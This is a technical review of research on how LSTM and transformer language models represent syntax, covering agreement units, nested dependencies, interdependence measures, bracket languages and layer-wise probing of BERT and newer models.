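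Giulianelli and colleagues also intervened in the network right after the subject, shifting the states of both layers slightly in the direction that their probes associated with the correct number. The network then processed the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original English sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. This shows that the network uses the information that the probes detect. It is not a way to build a better network, because they needed the correct answer to choose the direction.

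The experiment changed both layers at once, so it does not show what the first layer passes to the second. A direct test would make only the first layer's state at "boys" resemble its state at "boy" and hold the second layer's previous state fixed. If unit 776 then failed to store a plural, the second layer would be getting number from the first. A similar test at "watches" and "greets" could show whether the first layer helps unit 1150 distinguish the two verbs.

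### One dependency inside another

A network with so few long-range units should have trouble tracking two subjects at once. In "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer", the network has to store the plural number of "sons" until it reaches "avoid" and the singular number of "girl" until "loves". If "sons" occupies the long-range units, only the short-range units remain for "girl", and these switch to plural at "fathers". The network should therefore get the outer verb, "avoid", right and the inner verb, "loves", wrong.

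Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked whether the long-range units found in one English network also appeared in Italian networks. Across 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit's gates worked as they did in English. Some of these units stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. A few units also carried grammatical gender. They did not look for an Italian counterpart of unit 1150.

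They then compared four kinds of sentence. The results below are for sentences in which the two subjects differ in number.

| Sentence, in English | Verb tested | Network | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sons say that the boy loves | loves | almost no errors | few errors |
| The sons say that the friend next to the boys knows | knows | almost no errors | few errors |
| The sons that the boy observes avoid | observes | better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
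| The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid | loves | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

The network handled the first two kinds well because it no longer needs the number of the first subject when it stores the number of the second. The main number unit's activity returned to baseline after "say" and then encoded the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, the unit held the number of the outer subject until the outer verb, and the network did better on that verb than on the inner one. In the last kind of sentence, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as predicted.

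To compare the network with people, Lakretz and colleagues asked 61 native Italian speakers to read sentences one word at a time and report any errors they noticed. The participants missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. The researchers had predicted this from the network. They had also predicted that extra words between the inner subject and its verb would make the inner verb much harder, but this effect was not significant in people. The difference between people and the network may be one of degree, with people able to track two distant subjects and the network only one.

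The limit does not come from the LSTM unit itself. *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) trained recurrent networks on an artificial language with deeply nested agreement and found a single unit that carried the numbers of several nouns. But none of the networks generalised reliably to sentences nested more deeply than those in training, so they had learned to handle a certain amount of nesting without learning a rule that applies at any depth. The LSTM-based ones did well on the outermost and innermost subject-verb pairs and poorly on those in the middle.

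### How much do shortcuts explain?

A network can score well on agreement by using rules of thumb that need no parse tree. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, looked for such rules by comparing people's errors with those of single-layer LSTMs trained on number labels. Both made more errors when an attractor came before the verb. But the networks had much more trouble with attractors in relative clauses, as in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", than with those in prepositional phrases, while people had slightly less trouble with the ones in relative clauses. Adding a second attractor increased the networks' errors but not people's.

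The networks seemed to treat relative clauses as short. After "The lion that the tigers", the next verb should be plural, to agree with "tigers". When Linzen and Leonard lengthened the phrase to "the extremely hungry tigers", the networks more often predicted a singular verb, as if the relative clause had already ended and "lion" were the subject again. The 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues had found a unit that could produce such errors. After "that", it switched to the number of the second noun, but its signal for being inside a relative clause weakened as the clause went on.

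These networks were different from the one with unit 1150, so their shortcuts do not show that it relies on the same ones. According to Lakretz and colleagues, Kuncoro and others suggested that the network simply carries forward the number of the first noun in the sentence. Many of the 2019 results are compatible with this, because the subject is the first noun in every template. The Italian results are not compatible, because after "The sons say that", the main number unit stopped storing the number of "sons" and stored that of the second subject. The unit also does not simply hold a noun's number until the next verb, since in nested sentences it kept the outer subject's number past the inner verb. It must respond to some difference between the two constructions, although the position of "that" might be enough to distinguish them.

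Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, doubt that the network has a general mechanism for agreement. For pairs of test sentences, they calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the choice between singular and plural. The weights that mattered for one sentence were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another. This fits the division between long-range and short-range units, but it does not rule out a small shared circuit. The connections into units 776 and 988 make up about 10,400 of the 6.8 million weights in the two layers, so their contribution could easily go undetected in a comparison of all the weights.

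Mitchell and Bowers' other experiment bears more directly on stacking. They retrained the same two-layer design on English text altered in ways not found in any human language, then tested agreement across the altered part.

| Training text | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Word order reversed from a random point onwards | 79.3% |
| One random word inserted 23 times in a row | 73.2% |
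| Every word swapped for another from a random point onwards | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the scores varied enough between training runs to hide a gap of several points. If stacking inclined a network to build phrases out of words, both changes should have made agreement clearly harder to learn, because reversing half a sentence scrambles its phrases and a word repeated 23 times contains none. Two LSTM layers instead seem able to keep track of a subject's number across almost any regular pattern in the training text, and in ordinary English many of those patterns happen to follow phrases and clauses.

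## What a single recurrent layer can build without stacking

The agreement circuit that Lakretz and colleagues found works through connections inside one layer, but that layer sits on top of another. Networks with only one recurrent layer are a cleaner test of whether stacking is necessary. If they also combine words into phrases, such composition does not require stacking, although stacking may still make it easier.

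In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) looked for composition in single-layer LSTMs. An earlier version of the paper, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), describes two ways a network could build the meaning of "The chimney sweep has sick lungs". The network could combine all the words at once, or first combine "sick" with "lungs" and then join the result to the rest. If it builds phrases first, "sick" and "lungs" should depend on each other more than "chimney" and "has" do.

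### Splitting a hidden state between words

To measure this, Saphra and Lopez needed to know how much each word contributes to a hidden state. They used contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed for LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance*. The researcher picks a word or phrase and reruns the LSTM's equations while keeping two running totals, one for what comes from the chosen words alone and one for everything else.

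1. At each gate, the method divides the output between the contributions that went in. This isn't simple addition, because the gate applies a nonlinear function to their sum. For two contributions $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a tanh, the share of $y_1$ is its effect averaged over both orders of adding them:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both contributions are 1, either would give 0.76 alone, but together they give only 0.96, so each gets a share of 0.48.

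2. The LSTM then multiplies the input gate by the proposed new content. Suppose the chosen words contribute $a_i$ to the gate and $a_g$ to the content, while the other words contribute $b_i$ and $b_g$. Leaving out constants, the product is

$$(a_i + b_i)(a_g + b_g) = a_i a_g + b_i b_g + (a_i b_g + b_i a_g)$$

Only $a_i a_g$ comes from the chosen words alone. The method adds the other terms, including the mixed ones in parentheses, to the total for everything else.

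3. Both totals pass through the memory cell and the output gate to the next step, where the procedure repeats.

Murdoch and colleagues tried the method on an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", which is negative overall, the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The older methods in their comparison scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because they could not separate the word from its context.

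Saphra and Lopez turned the mixed terms into a measure, decompositional interdependence. For two words or groups of words, A and B, it is

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the separate contributions of A and B to the hidden state at whichever comes later, and $h_{A \cup B}$ is their joint contribution. Only the joint contribution includes the mixed terms between A and B, so the subtraction isolates the interaction.

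In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, $h_A = (1, 1)$, $h_B = (2, 0)$ and $h_{A \cup B} = (3, 4)$. The separate contributions add up to (3, 1), which differs from $h_{A \cup B}$ by (0, 3). This difference has length 3 and $h_{A \cup B}$ has length 5, so the interdependence is 3/5 = 0.6. If $h_{A \cup B}$ were (3, 1), the interdependence would be 0, and each word would contribute the same with or without the other.

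### Interdependence and the parse tree

Saphra and Lopez trained a single-layer LSTM with 400 units on WikiText-2 and measured interdependence in English sentences with labelled dependencies. They defined the distance between two words in the parse tree as the number of dependency links connecting them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is next to both "student" and "questions", but is one link from "questions" and three from "student".

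Words closer together in the sentence were more interdependent, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart. Among these pairs, interdependence generally fell as distance in the syntax tree grew, and the trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. The trend also held when they separated grammatical words, such as determiners and prepositions, from content words, such as nouns and adjectives.

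In the layer comparisons by Blevins and colleagues, the structure could have come from the probe. This measure avoids that problem because Saphra and Lopez trained no probe. One layer is evidently enough for an LSTM to combine words in a way that partly follows the parse tree.

The result does not show that the network represents phrases as units. Directly linked words also tend to occur together, and a network may process a common pair such as "trick questions" as a fixed expression. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure on two transformers. Interaction again fell with distance in the tree, but it was also often stronger between words of the same idiom, such as "break a leg". Saphra and Lopez themselves argue that the frequency and predictability of phrases strongly affect interdependence, and separating grammatical words from content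 words controls for this only roughly.

The method also has to divide credit between a word and its interactions. The two totals reproduce the network's output with a relative error below 0.00001, but Saphra and Lopez caution that the division of credit is less certain. The interdependence measure relies on that division. They also did not remove the interactions to see which predictions changed, so the English experiment does not show whether the network uses them.

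### Learning a long pattern around a short one

Saphra and Lopez then asked how such combinations arise during training. In "Either Socrates is mortal or not", "either" predicts "or" regardless of what comes between them. A network could learn this rule directly, or first learn to represent "Socrates is mortal" and then build the longer pattern around it.

They tested this on an artificial text of a million symbols, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted 1,000 copies of a pattern consisting of a start symbol, one of 100 different spans of random symbols, and an end symbol, representing "either", the clause and "or". In one version, the spans occurred only inside the pattern, and in the other they were also common elsewhere. They trained a single-layer LSTM with 200 units on each version.

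| | Unfamiliar spans | Familiar spans |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of each span inside the pattern | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrences of each span elsewhere | practically none | 1,000 |
| How often the end symbol follows the span | almost always | about 1% of the time |
| Predicting the end symbol after spans from training | learned more slowly | learned faster |
| Predicting the end symbol after new random spans | learned | not learned |

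The network with familiar spans learned the pattern sooner but could not apply it to new spans. Still, it had learned to use the start symbol rather than just memorising whole sequences. Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the start symbol's contribution on new spans, and that contribution alone predicted the end symbol at the right place. It began to do so earlier in training than in the other network.

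The two networks used the start symbol differently. With spans of eight symbols, the network trained on unfamiliar spans gave the end symbol a high probability from the start symbol's contribution alone. In the network trained on familiar spans, the probability rose with each symbol of the span. The span alone could not explain this rise, since 99% of its occurrences were outside the pattern. The interdependence between the start symbol and the span was also higher in this network and grew throughout training.

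Faster learning alone would be weak evidence that the network builds long patterns from short ones. When a span is unpredictable, the errors inside it dominate the training signal, which delays learning of the long-range rule for reasons unrelated to composition. Saphra and Lopez recognised this and relied instead on the interdependence measurements, which support their conclusion that the network used familiar spans as scaffolding for the longer pattern.

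However, the scaffolding worked only when the span in the middle was one of the strings the network had memorised. A speaker who knows "either ... or" can put a new clause in the middle because it is a clause, but the artificial spans had no internal structure or grammatical category from which the network could have learned anything more general. The experiment therefore shows a long pattern building on a short one, but not on an abstract phrase. Saphra and Lopez also warn that natural language is predictable in ways other than through memorised strings, so an LSTM may learn its long-range rules differently.

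### Learning order and layer order

People who say that a network builds language step by step, from letters to words to phrases, may mean the order in which it learns patterns during training or the order in which it computes them once trained. In the artificial-text experiment, the network learned the short span first and the long pattern later, but the same 200 units represented both. We therefore cannot infer from the order of learning which layer represents what.

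Short patterns also have an advantage in training that doesn't depend on architecture, because they are usually more frequent and more consistent. Saphra and Lopez found that patterns with longer spans took more examples to learn. In their earlier work, an LSTM acquired information about a document's topic much later in training than information about parts of speech. A stack could show the same sequence even if none of its layers specialized.

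A stack could end up with a clear hierarchy of layers without learning them from the bottom up. In training, the error signal reaches all the layers at once, so the top layer may begin to track topics or punctuation while the lower layers are still changing. Testing the stacking claim requires comparing a network's layers at one point in training, while determining the learning order requires comparing the same network at several points.

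### A sentiment unit

A famous example of an abstract feature in a recurrent network comes from a single layer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, an LSTM variant that also multiplies the current input by the previous state. Training used no labels showing which reviews were positive.

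One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the text was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. Changing the unit's value also changed the text the network generated, which shows that the network uses it. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote negative ones, though some of these contained positive sentences.

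A single layer can link spelling to meaning, since a network that reads bytes must at least distinguish "great" from "greasy" to detect sentiment. It is less clear that the sentiment unit needs to represent phrases. An older classifier that used only sequences of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. A running total of short cues would explain most of the unit's accuracy, and such a total is abstract but not hierarchical. Radford and colleagues also suspected that their network focused on the last few sentences of long reviews.

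### How much memory nesting needs

Sentiment can build up over a text, but nested structure requires a network to remember several open items in order. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, calculated how many units this takes. They studied strings of correctly nested brackets of *k* types, with at most *m* open at once. This limit is realistic because people rarely nest clauses more than three deep.

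They proved that one LSTM layer can produce exactly the allowed strings, of any length, with this many units:

$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$$

A simple recurrent layer needs twice as many. For two bracket types and a depth of three, the LSTM needs 3 × 3 × 1 − 3 = 6 units. Their construction divides the memory cells into three slots of two units, with (1, 0) for an open round bracket and (0, 1) for an open curly one. The slots change as follows while the network reads `( { } { ( ) } )`:

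| Symbol read | ( | { | } | { | ( | ) | } | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | – |
| Slot 2 | – | { | – | { | { | { | – | – |
| Slot 3 | – | – | – | – | ( | – | – | – |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | } | ) | } | ) | } | ) | none |

At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only for the first free slot, and the forget gate keeps everything else. At a closing bracket, the forget gate clears the last occupied slot. The output gate lets only the last occupied slot into the hidden state, so the network always has the bracket it must close next. When slot 3 is full, no further bracket can open.

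No design could use much less memory than this LSTM, because the network has to distinguish all $k^m$ possible sequences of *m* open brackets, which takes at least $m \log_2 k$ bits. With 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three, the LSTM needs 150 units. The simplest general construction, with a separate unit for each state, would need about $10^{20}$.

By the same count, six units could store whether each of three nested subjects is singular or plural. The Italian agreement networks had 1,300 units, enough for a stack of subjects, but they had not learned one.

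Brackets are easier to process than language partly because each symbol shows whether it opens or closes, whereas a network reading English has to work out whether a noun is a subject and which verb belongs to it. A lower layer could help by supplying this information, and the proof does not cover how a network would compute it.

### Do trained LSTMs learn the rule?

Hewitt and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that training finds them. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) trained LSTMs on 500,000 strings, each containing 100 brackets of two types, and had them predict the type of a closing bracket. With 50 units, the error rate was only 0.38%.

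Like a stack, the network also forgot brackets that no longer mattered for later predictions. A probe predicted the type of the fourth-to-last bracket from the state of an LSTM with 20 units. Its error rate was below 1.8% if that bracket still mattered for later predictions and 33% if its clause had already closed.

But the LSTMs did not generalise well. When Sennhauser and Berwick trained networks of ten units only on odd nesting depths, their error rate was 5.9 times as high on even depths as on odd ones. The number of units needed to keep errors below 5% grew exponentially with depth, whereas in the construction by Hewitt and colleagues it grows in proportion to depth. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the networks had learned a statistical approximation rather than the rules.

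That conclusion is too strong for LSTMs in general. Hewitt and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs of the size their formula gives, with up to 128 bracket types and a depth of three or five. After training on 20 million symbols, the networks closed brackets with an error below 0.0001, even in strings up to twice as long as any in training. With 128 types, only 31% of the combinations of open brackets in the test had occurred in training, so the networks could not have memorised them all.

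Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, help explain the difference. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 brackets of two types and counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, accuracy was 75.1% with unlimited depth and 99.6% with a maximum depth of ten. Performance declined gradually at depths beyond those in training. The LSTMs had learned a procedure that works for any length but only a limited depth, as expected of a memory with a fixed number of slots. Some of these LSTMs may have had two layers, so they are weaker evidence about single layers than the networks of Hewitt and colleagues.

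### What more layers may add

A single layer can compose, but a stack can apply more computation to each input before the network produces an output. Lizaire and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no memory, in which the network outputs the sine of its current input. Networks with one layer did much worse than networks with two, and two layers solved the task with the fewest parameters. This shows that a second layer can help even without any demand on memory, although these networks applied their nonlinear function only between layers, which favours depth.

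Lizaire and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks that multiply their input by their previous state. Each extra layer allows another multiplication within the same step, so the network can compute more complex combinations of its inputs. Adding units to a layer does not have this effect. LSTM gates also multiply, so something similar may hold for LSTMs. On Shakespeare's text, however, multiplicative networks improved somewhat with a second layer but did not improve further with four.

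Depth can also strengthen the link between distant parts of a sequence. In *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017) wrote a network's output as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends only on the first half of the input and one that depends only on the second half. The minimum number of terms needed measures how intricately the network relates the two halves, and a single term means they don't interact. For a type of multiplicative network, they proved that the maximum of this measure grows steeply with sequence length in two-layer networks but does not grow with length in one-layer networks.

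This is consistent with the results on brackets. To close brackets nested at most three deep, a network has to carry the same small amount of information from the first half of the string to the second, however long the string is. A single layer with enough units can do that. The advantage that Levine and colleagues proved applies to dependencies that become more complex as the text gets longer, which dependencies with limited nesting do not.

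Neither proof involves words or phrases, so neither shows that the extra processing goes into building larger constituents. A direct test would be to train one-layer and two-layer LSTMs with the same number of parameters on the same text, then measure how steeply interdependence falls with distance in the parse tree. If it fell in the same way for both, the second layer's benefit would probably come from memory or from other processing at each step.

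## Where syntax is found in the layers of transformers

Transformers have no recurrence, so what one position computes in a layer is available to other positions only in later layers. In "the keys to the cabinet", the first layer can copy information about the second "the" to "cabinet" and mark "the cabinet" as a noun phrase. Other words can use that only from the second layer on. If the second layer then marks "to the cabinet" as a phrase at the position of "to", "keys" can use that only from the third layer on.

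This makes transformers a favourable case for the stacking claim, but they do not have to build phrases. An attention head can attend directly to a distant word, so the network might identify a subject as singular or plural without first building the phrases in between.

### BERT as a pipeline

The debate began with BERT, a transformer trained mainly to predict hidden words. Its attention heads use both earlier and later words. The smaller version has 12 layers and the larger one has 24. Two 2019 papers compared these layers to the stages of older language software, which labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out its meaning.

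Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks. These included parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, which links expressions that refer to the same thing. To find the layer at which BERT solves a task, they trained one probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer (layer 0), another on layers 0 and 1 together, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. Each probe learned how much weight to give each layer. The gain $\Delta^{(l)}$ from layer *l* is the difference in score between the probe that includes this layer and the one that stops just below it. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

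$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

Suppose the probe scores 60 with layer 0 alone, then 80, 86 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added, and later layers bring no improvement. The gains are 20, 6 and 4, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4)/30, or about 1.5. This calculation leaves out cases that layer 0 already solves.

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT had the same general order, and each task tended to appear at the same relative depth, about half as many layers up. If parsing took a fixed number of steps, the larger network could finish it at the same layer as the smaller one. A task's position therefore seems to depend partly on how many layers the network has.

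Individual sentences often broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a sports team. A poster by Tenney and colleagues on the same work reports that, by layer 2 or 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the one being "smoked", but they changed its type from a place to an organisation only in layers 3 to 7. A fact about the whole clause thus became readable before a fact about a single word. Tenney and colleagues suggested that BERT used the word's role in the clause to correct its type, but they did not intervene on the model to check.

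In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used ten tasks to probe the 12-layer version of BERT. They used the vector of a marker that opens every text and serves as a summary of it. They concluded that surface information is in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

| Task | Classed as | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
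|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Surface | 93.9 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 3 |
| Which word it contains | Surface | 24.9 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 6 |
| Sequence of top constituents | Syntax | 63.6 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 7 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | Syntax | 50.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Tense | Meaning | 82.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 9 |
| Number of the subject | Meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 6 |
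| Number of the object | Meaning | 76.7 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 7 |
| Is a noun or verb replaced at random? | Meaning | 49.9 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 12 |
| Are two joined clauses swapped? | Meaning | 53.9 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 9 |

They also looked at phrases directly and found them clearest in the lowest layers. They represented 3,000 short phrases by the states of their first and last words, as Peters and colleagues had done for the LSTM. A program grouped the phrases by similarity without seeing their types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups matched the real phrase types with a score of 0.38 in layer 1 and less than 0.20 from layer 7 upwards. The first and last words of a short phrase such as "to demonstrate" often reveal its type, so the higher score does not mean that layer 1 builds phrases.

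In BERT, upper layers helped most with subject-verb agreement when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. A probe for the verb's number scored 90.9% on layer 1 and 95.7% on layer 8 when there were no intervening nouns, and 40.4% and 75.7% when there was one. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs deeper layers for longer dependencies. But the best layer only moved from layer 8 with up to two intervening nouns to layer 9 with three or four, even though the average distance between subject and verb grew from 1.5 to 13.3.

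Another of their experiments fits the stacking claim better. They tried to reproduce each layer's vectors by adding up word vectors, each adjusted for the word's place in the sentence. In the first four layers, the fit was best when place meant position in the word order. From layer 5 upwards, position in the parse tree worked modestly better. In layer 9, for example, the error was 0.0249 with the tree and 0.0284 with left-to-right order.

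### Overlapping peaks

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed both papers and found that syntax and meaning are not clearly separated. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, as do four of the five meaning tasks.

Niu and colleagues measured the agreement between the order of the peaks and the proposed order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Some of the peaks also mean little. For example, accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to the top, so its peak at layer 9 could easily be noise.

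The result also depends on which tasks are labelled as syntax. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical. Counting these three tasks as syntax leaves two meaning tasks, which peak at layers 9 and 12, at or above the peak of every syntactic task. That would favour the pipeline, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

Their objection to the expected layer is more serious because it concerns how the measure works. In the earlier example, 20 of the 30 points came from layer 1 and the rest from layers 2 and 3. If another task also gains 20 points from layer 1, but then gains one point from each of layers 2 to 11, its expected layer is 85/30, or about 2.8. That is almost twice as high, although layer 1 contributes two-thirds of the gain in both cases. A high expected layer can therefore mean either that BERT solves a task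 late or that the task's gains are spread out.

This seems to have happened in BERT. According to Niu and colleagues, the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and from layer 1 for six of them. Tenney and colleagues themselves noted that the gains on some meaning tasks were spread across nearly all the layers. The expected layers correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but their second measure, the average layer by probe weight, did not (0.32, not statistically significant).

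Niu and colleagues then built a probe that weighted layers and words differently for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds on the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used. Tau was again moderate for all the tasks (0.503) and low without the surface tasks (0.134). The layers it relied on varied between sentences and between seeds. To predict the depth of the parse tree, the probe relied on prepositions at layer 3 on average and on nouns at layer 7, so the layer differed between kinds of words even within a single syntactic task. Researchers dispute how well such learned weights show where information is, but the variation between runs is a problem for any precise map of the layers.

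### Longer spans, later layers

Tasks also differ in how much of the sentence they involve, and Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that this difference can change the order of tasks across the layers. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last word that the probe has to label. Adding examples with longer contexts raised the expected layer for several tasks, including dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

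When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, such as the names of people and organisations, in every length range. But when they compared only long dependencies with short names, the order reversed. By changing the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks, though the data still ruled out most of the 5,040 possible rankings.

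The same explanation could apply to the later peaks for higher labels in the stacked LSTMs that Blevins and colleagues probed. Testing it would require comparing small and large constituents of the same length.

### What 337 articles report

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. Of these, 56 probing studies reported which layers syntax was easiest to read from, most often the middle ones. The studies typically described syntax as stronger in those layers but not confined to them. Graichen and colleagues contrast a strict pipeline with gradual, overlapping change across the layers, and their evidence fits gradual change better.

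A peak in the middle layers is weak evidence for the stacking claim, because it places syntax in one broad region without showing that phrases come before clauses within that region. The decline above the middle layers may have the same cause as in the stacked LSTMs, whose top layers specialised in what the output required.

The evidence that transformers represent syntax in some form is much stronger. Of 147 probing studies, 85% recovered syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues caution that researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Only 19% of studies intervened on the model, so most cannot show whether later layers compute syntax from earlier features or whether the network uses the syntactic information it contains.

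The review also excluded recurrent networks, and 58% of its results came from BERT and its variants, so the typical location it reports for syntax largely reflects that one family. BERT reads in both directions, while most current language models read only from left to right and cannot revise their representation of a word when later words arrive.

### Readable syntax and grammatical choices

If probes detect the syntax that a model relies on, models with higher probe scores should be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right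 if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Their main probe looks for the whole parse tree. It learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors,

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2,$$

approximates the number of dependency links between the words. Connecting the words by the shortest distances then gives a tree, and the score is the share of correct links. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues used the layer with the best score, which was usually in the first half or near the middle of the network.

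The probe scores explained only about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models (adjusted R² = 0.049), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For subject-verb agreement, they explained less than 1%. The scores did predict accuracy on pronouns such as "themselves". But a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained on similarities in word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which suggests that an isolated correlation may be accidental.

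With only 32 models, a weak relation could go undetected, and comparing models cannot show what happens within a single model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also examined individual sentences. For agreement, they checked whether the probe had found the link between the subject and its verb. In three of four difficult tests, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses. A network may still use syntax in a form that these probes miss, but a high probe score evidently does not show that the network will get the grammar right.

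Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap with verbs that determine who performs a later action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, while in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Choosing the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised". They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and tested seven models on them.

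Qwen3-14B chose correctly 58.3% of the time on paraphrases of sentences like the one with "promised", whereas the best probe on its hidden states was always right. The gap was only about 4 percentage points on sentences like the one with "told". The model seems to contain information that it does not use when it answers. However, the probe may only need to distinguish verbs like "promise" from verbs like "tell", which requires no representation of the clause. The probe's score is also the best over all layers and several combinations of words, so the comparison favours the probe.

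### Two recent ways to look without a probe

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) uses different evidence to argue that the layers are ordered. Penn was also one of the critics of the BERT pipeline in 2022. Instead of training a probe, the paper compares the directions and lengths of the word vectors in 100 paragraphs. It calls a word a repelling magnet if vectors that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long.

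In BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words, such as determiners and conjunctions. A word's magnetism correlated with whether it was a function or content word, and this correlation reached 0.8 in early layers and declined in later ones. Function words are also the most frequent words, so frequency may explain some of this pattern.

Liu and colleagues then altered versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. When they set the strong repelling magnets in early layers to zero, part-of-speech tagging accuracy dropped from 91% to below 10%, while performance on tasks that depend on meaning changed little. Removing strong attracting magnets from late layers had the opposite effect.

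This supports an order from word-level grammar to meaning, and it is stronger evidence than a probe score that the model uses the information. But the tasks also differ in how many correct answers they require. Labelling parts of speech requires one for every word, including those whose vectors the researchers removed, while judging whether a review is positive requires only one, which a word like "terrific" may settle. None of the tasks involved phrases, and Liu and colleagues removed nothing from the middle layers, where they found few strong magnets. The experiment therefore does not show that larger constituents are built from smaller ones.

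Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, come closer to testing for phrases. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they linked every token (a word or part of a word) to the earlier token with the most similar vector, which produces a tree. They then took all groups of four connected tokens and counted how many were made up of consecutive tokens in the text. If seven tokens form a chain in text order, all four possible groups are consecutive, but if the last six tokens all link to the first, only one of the 20 possible groups is.

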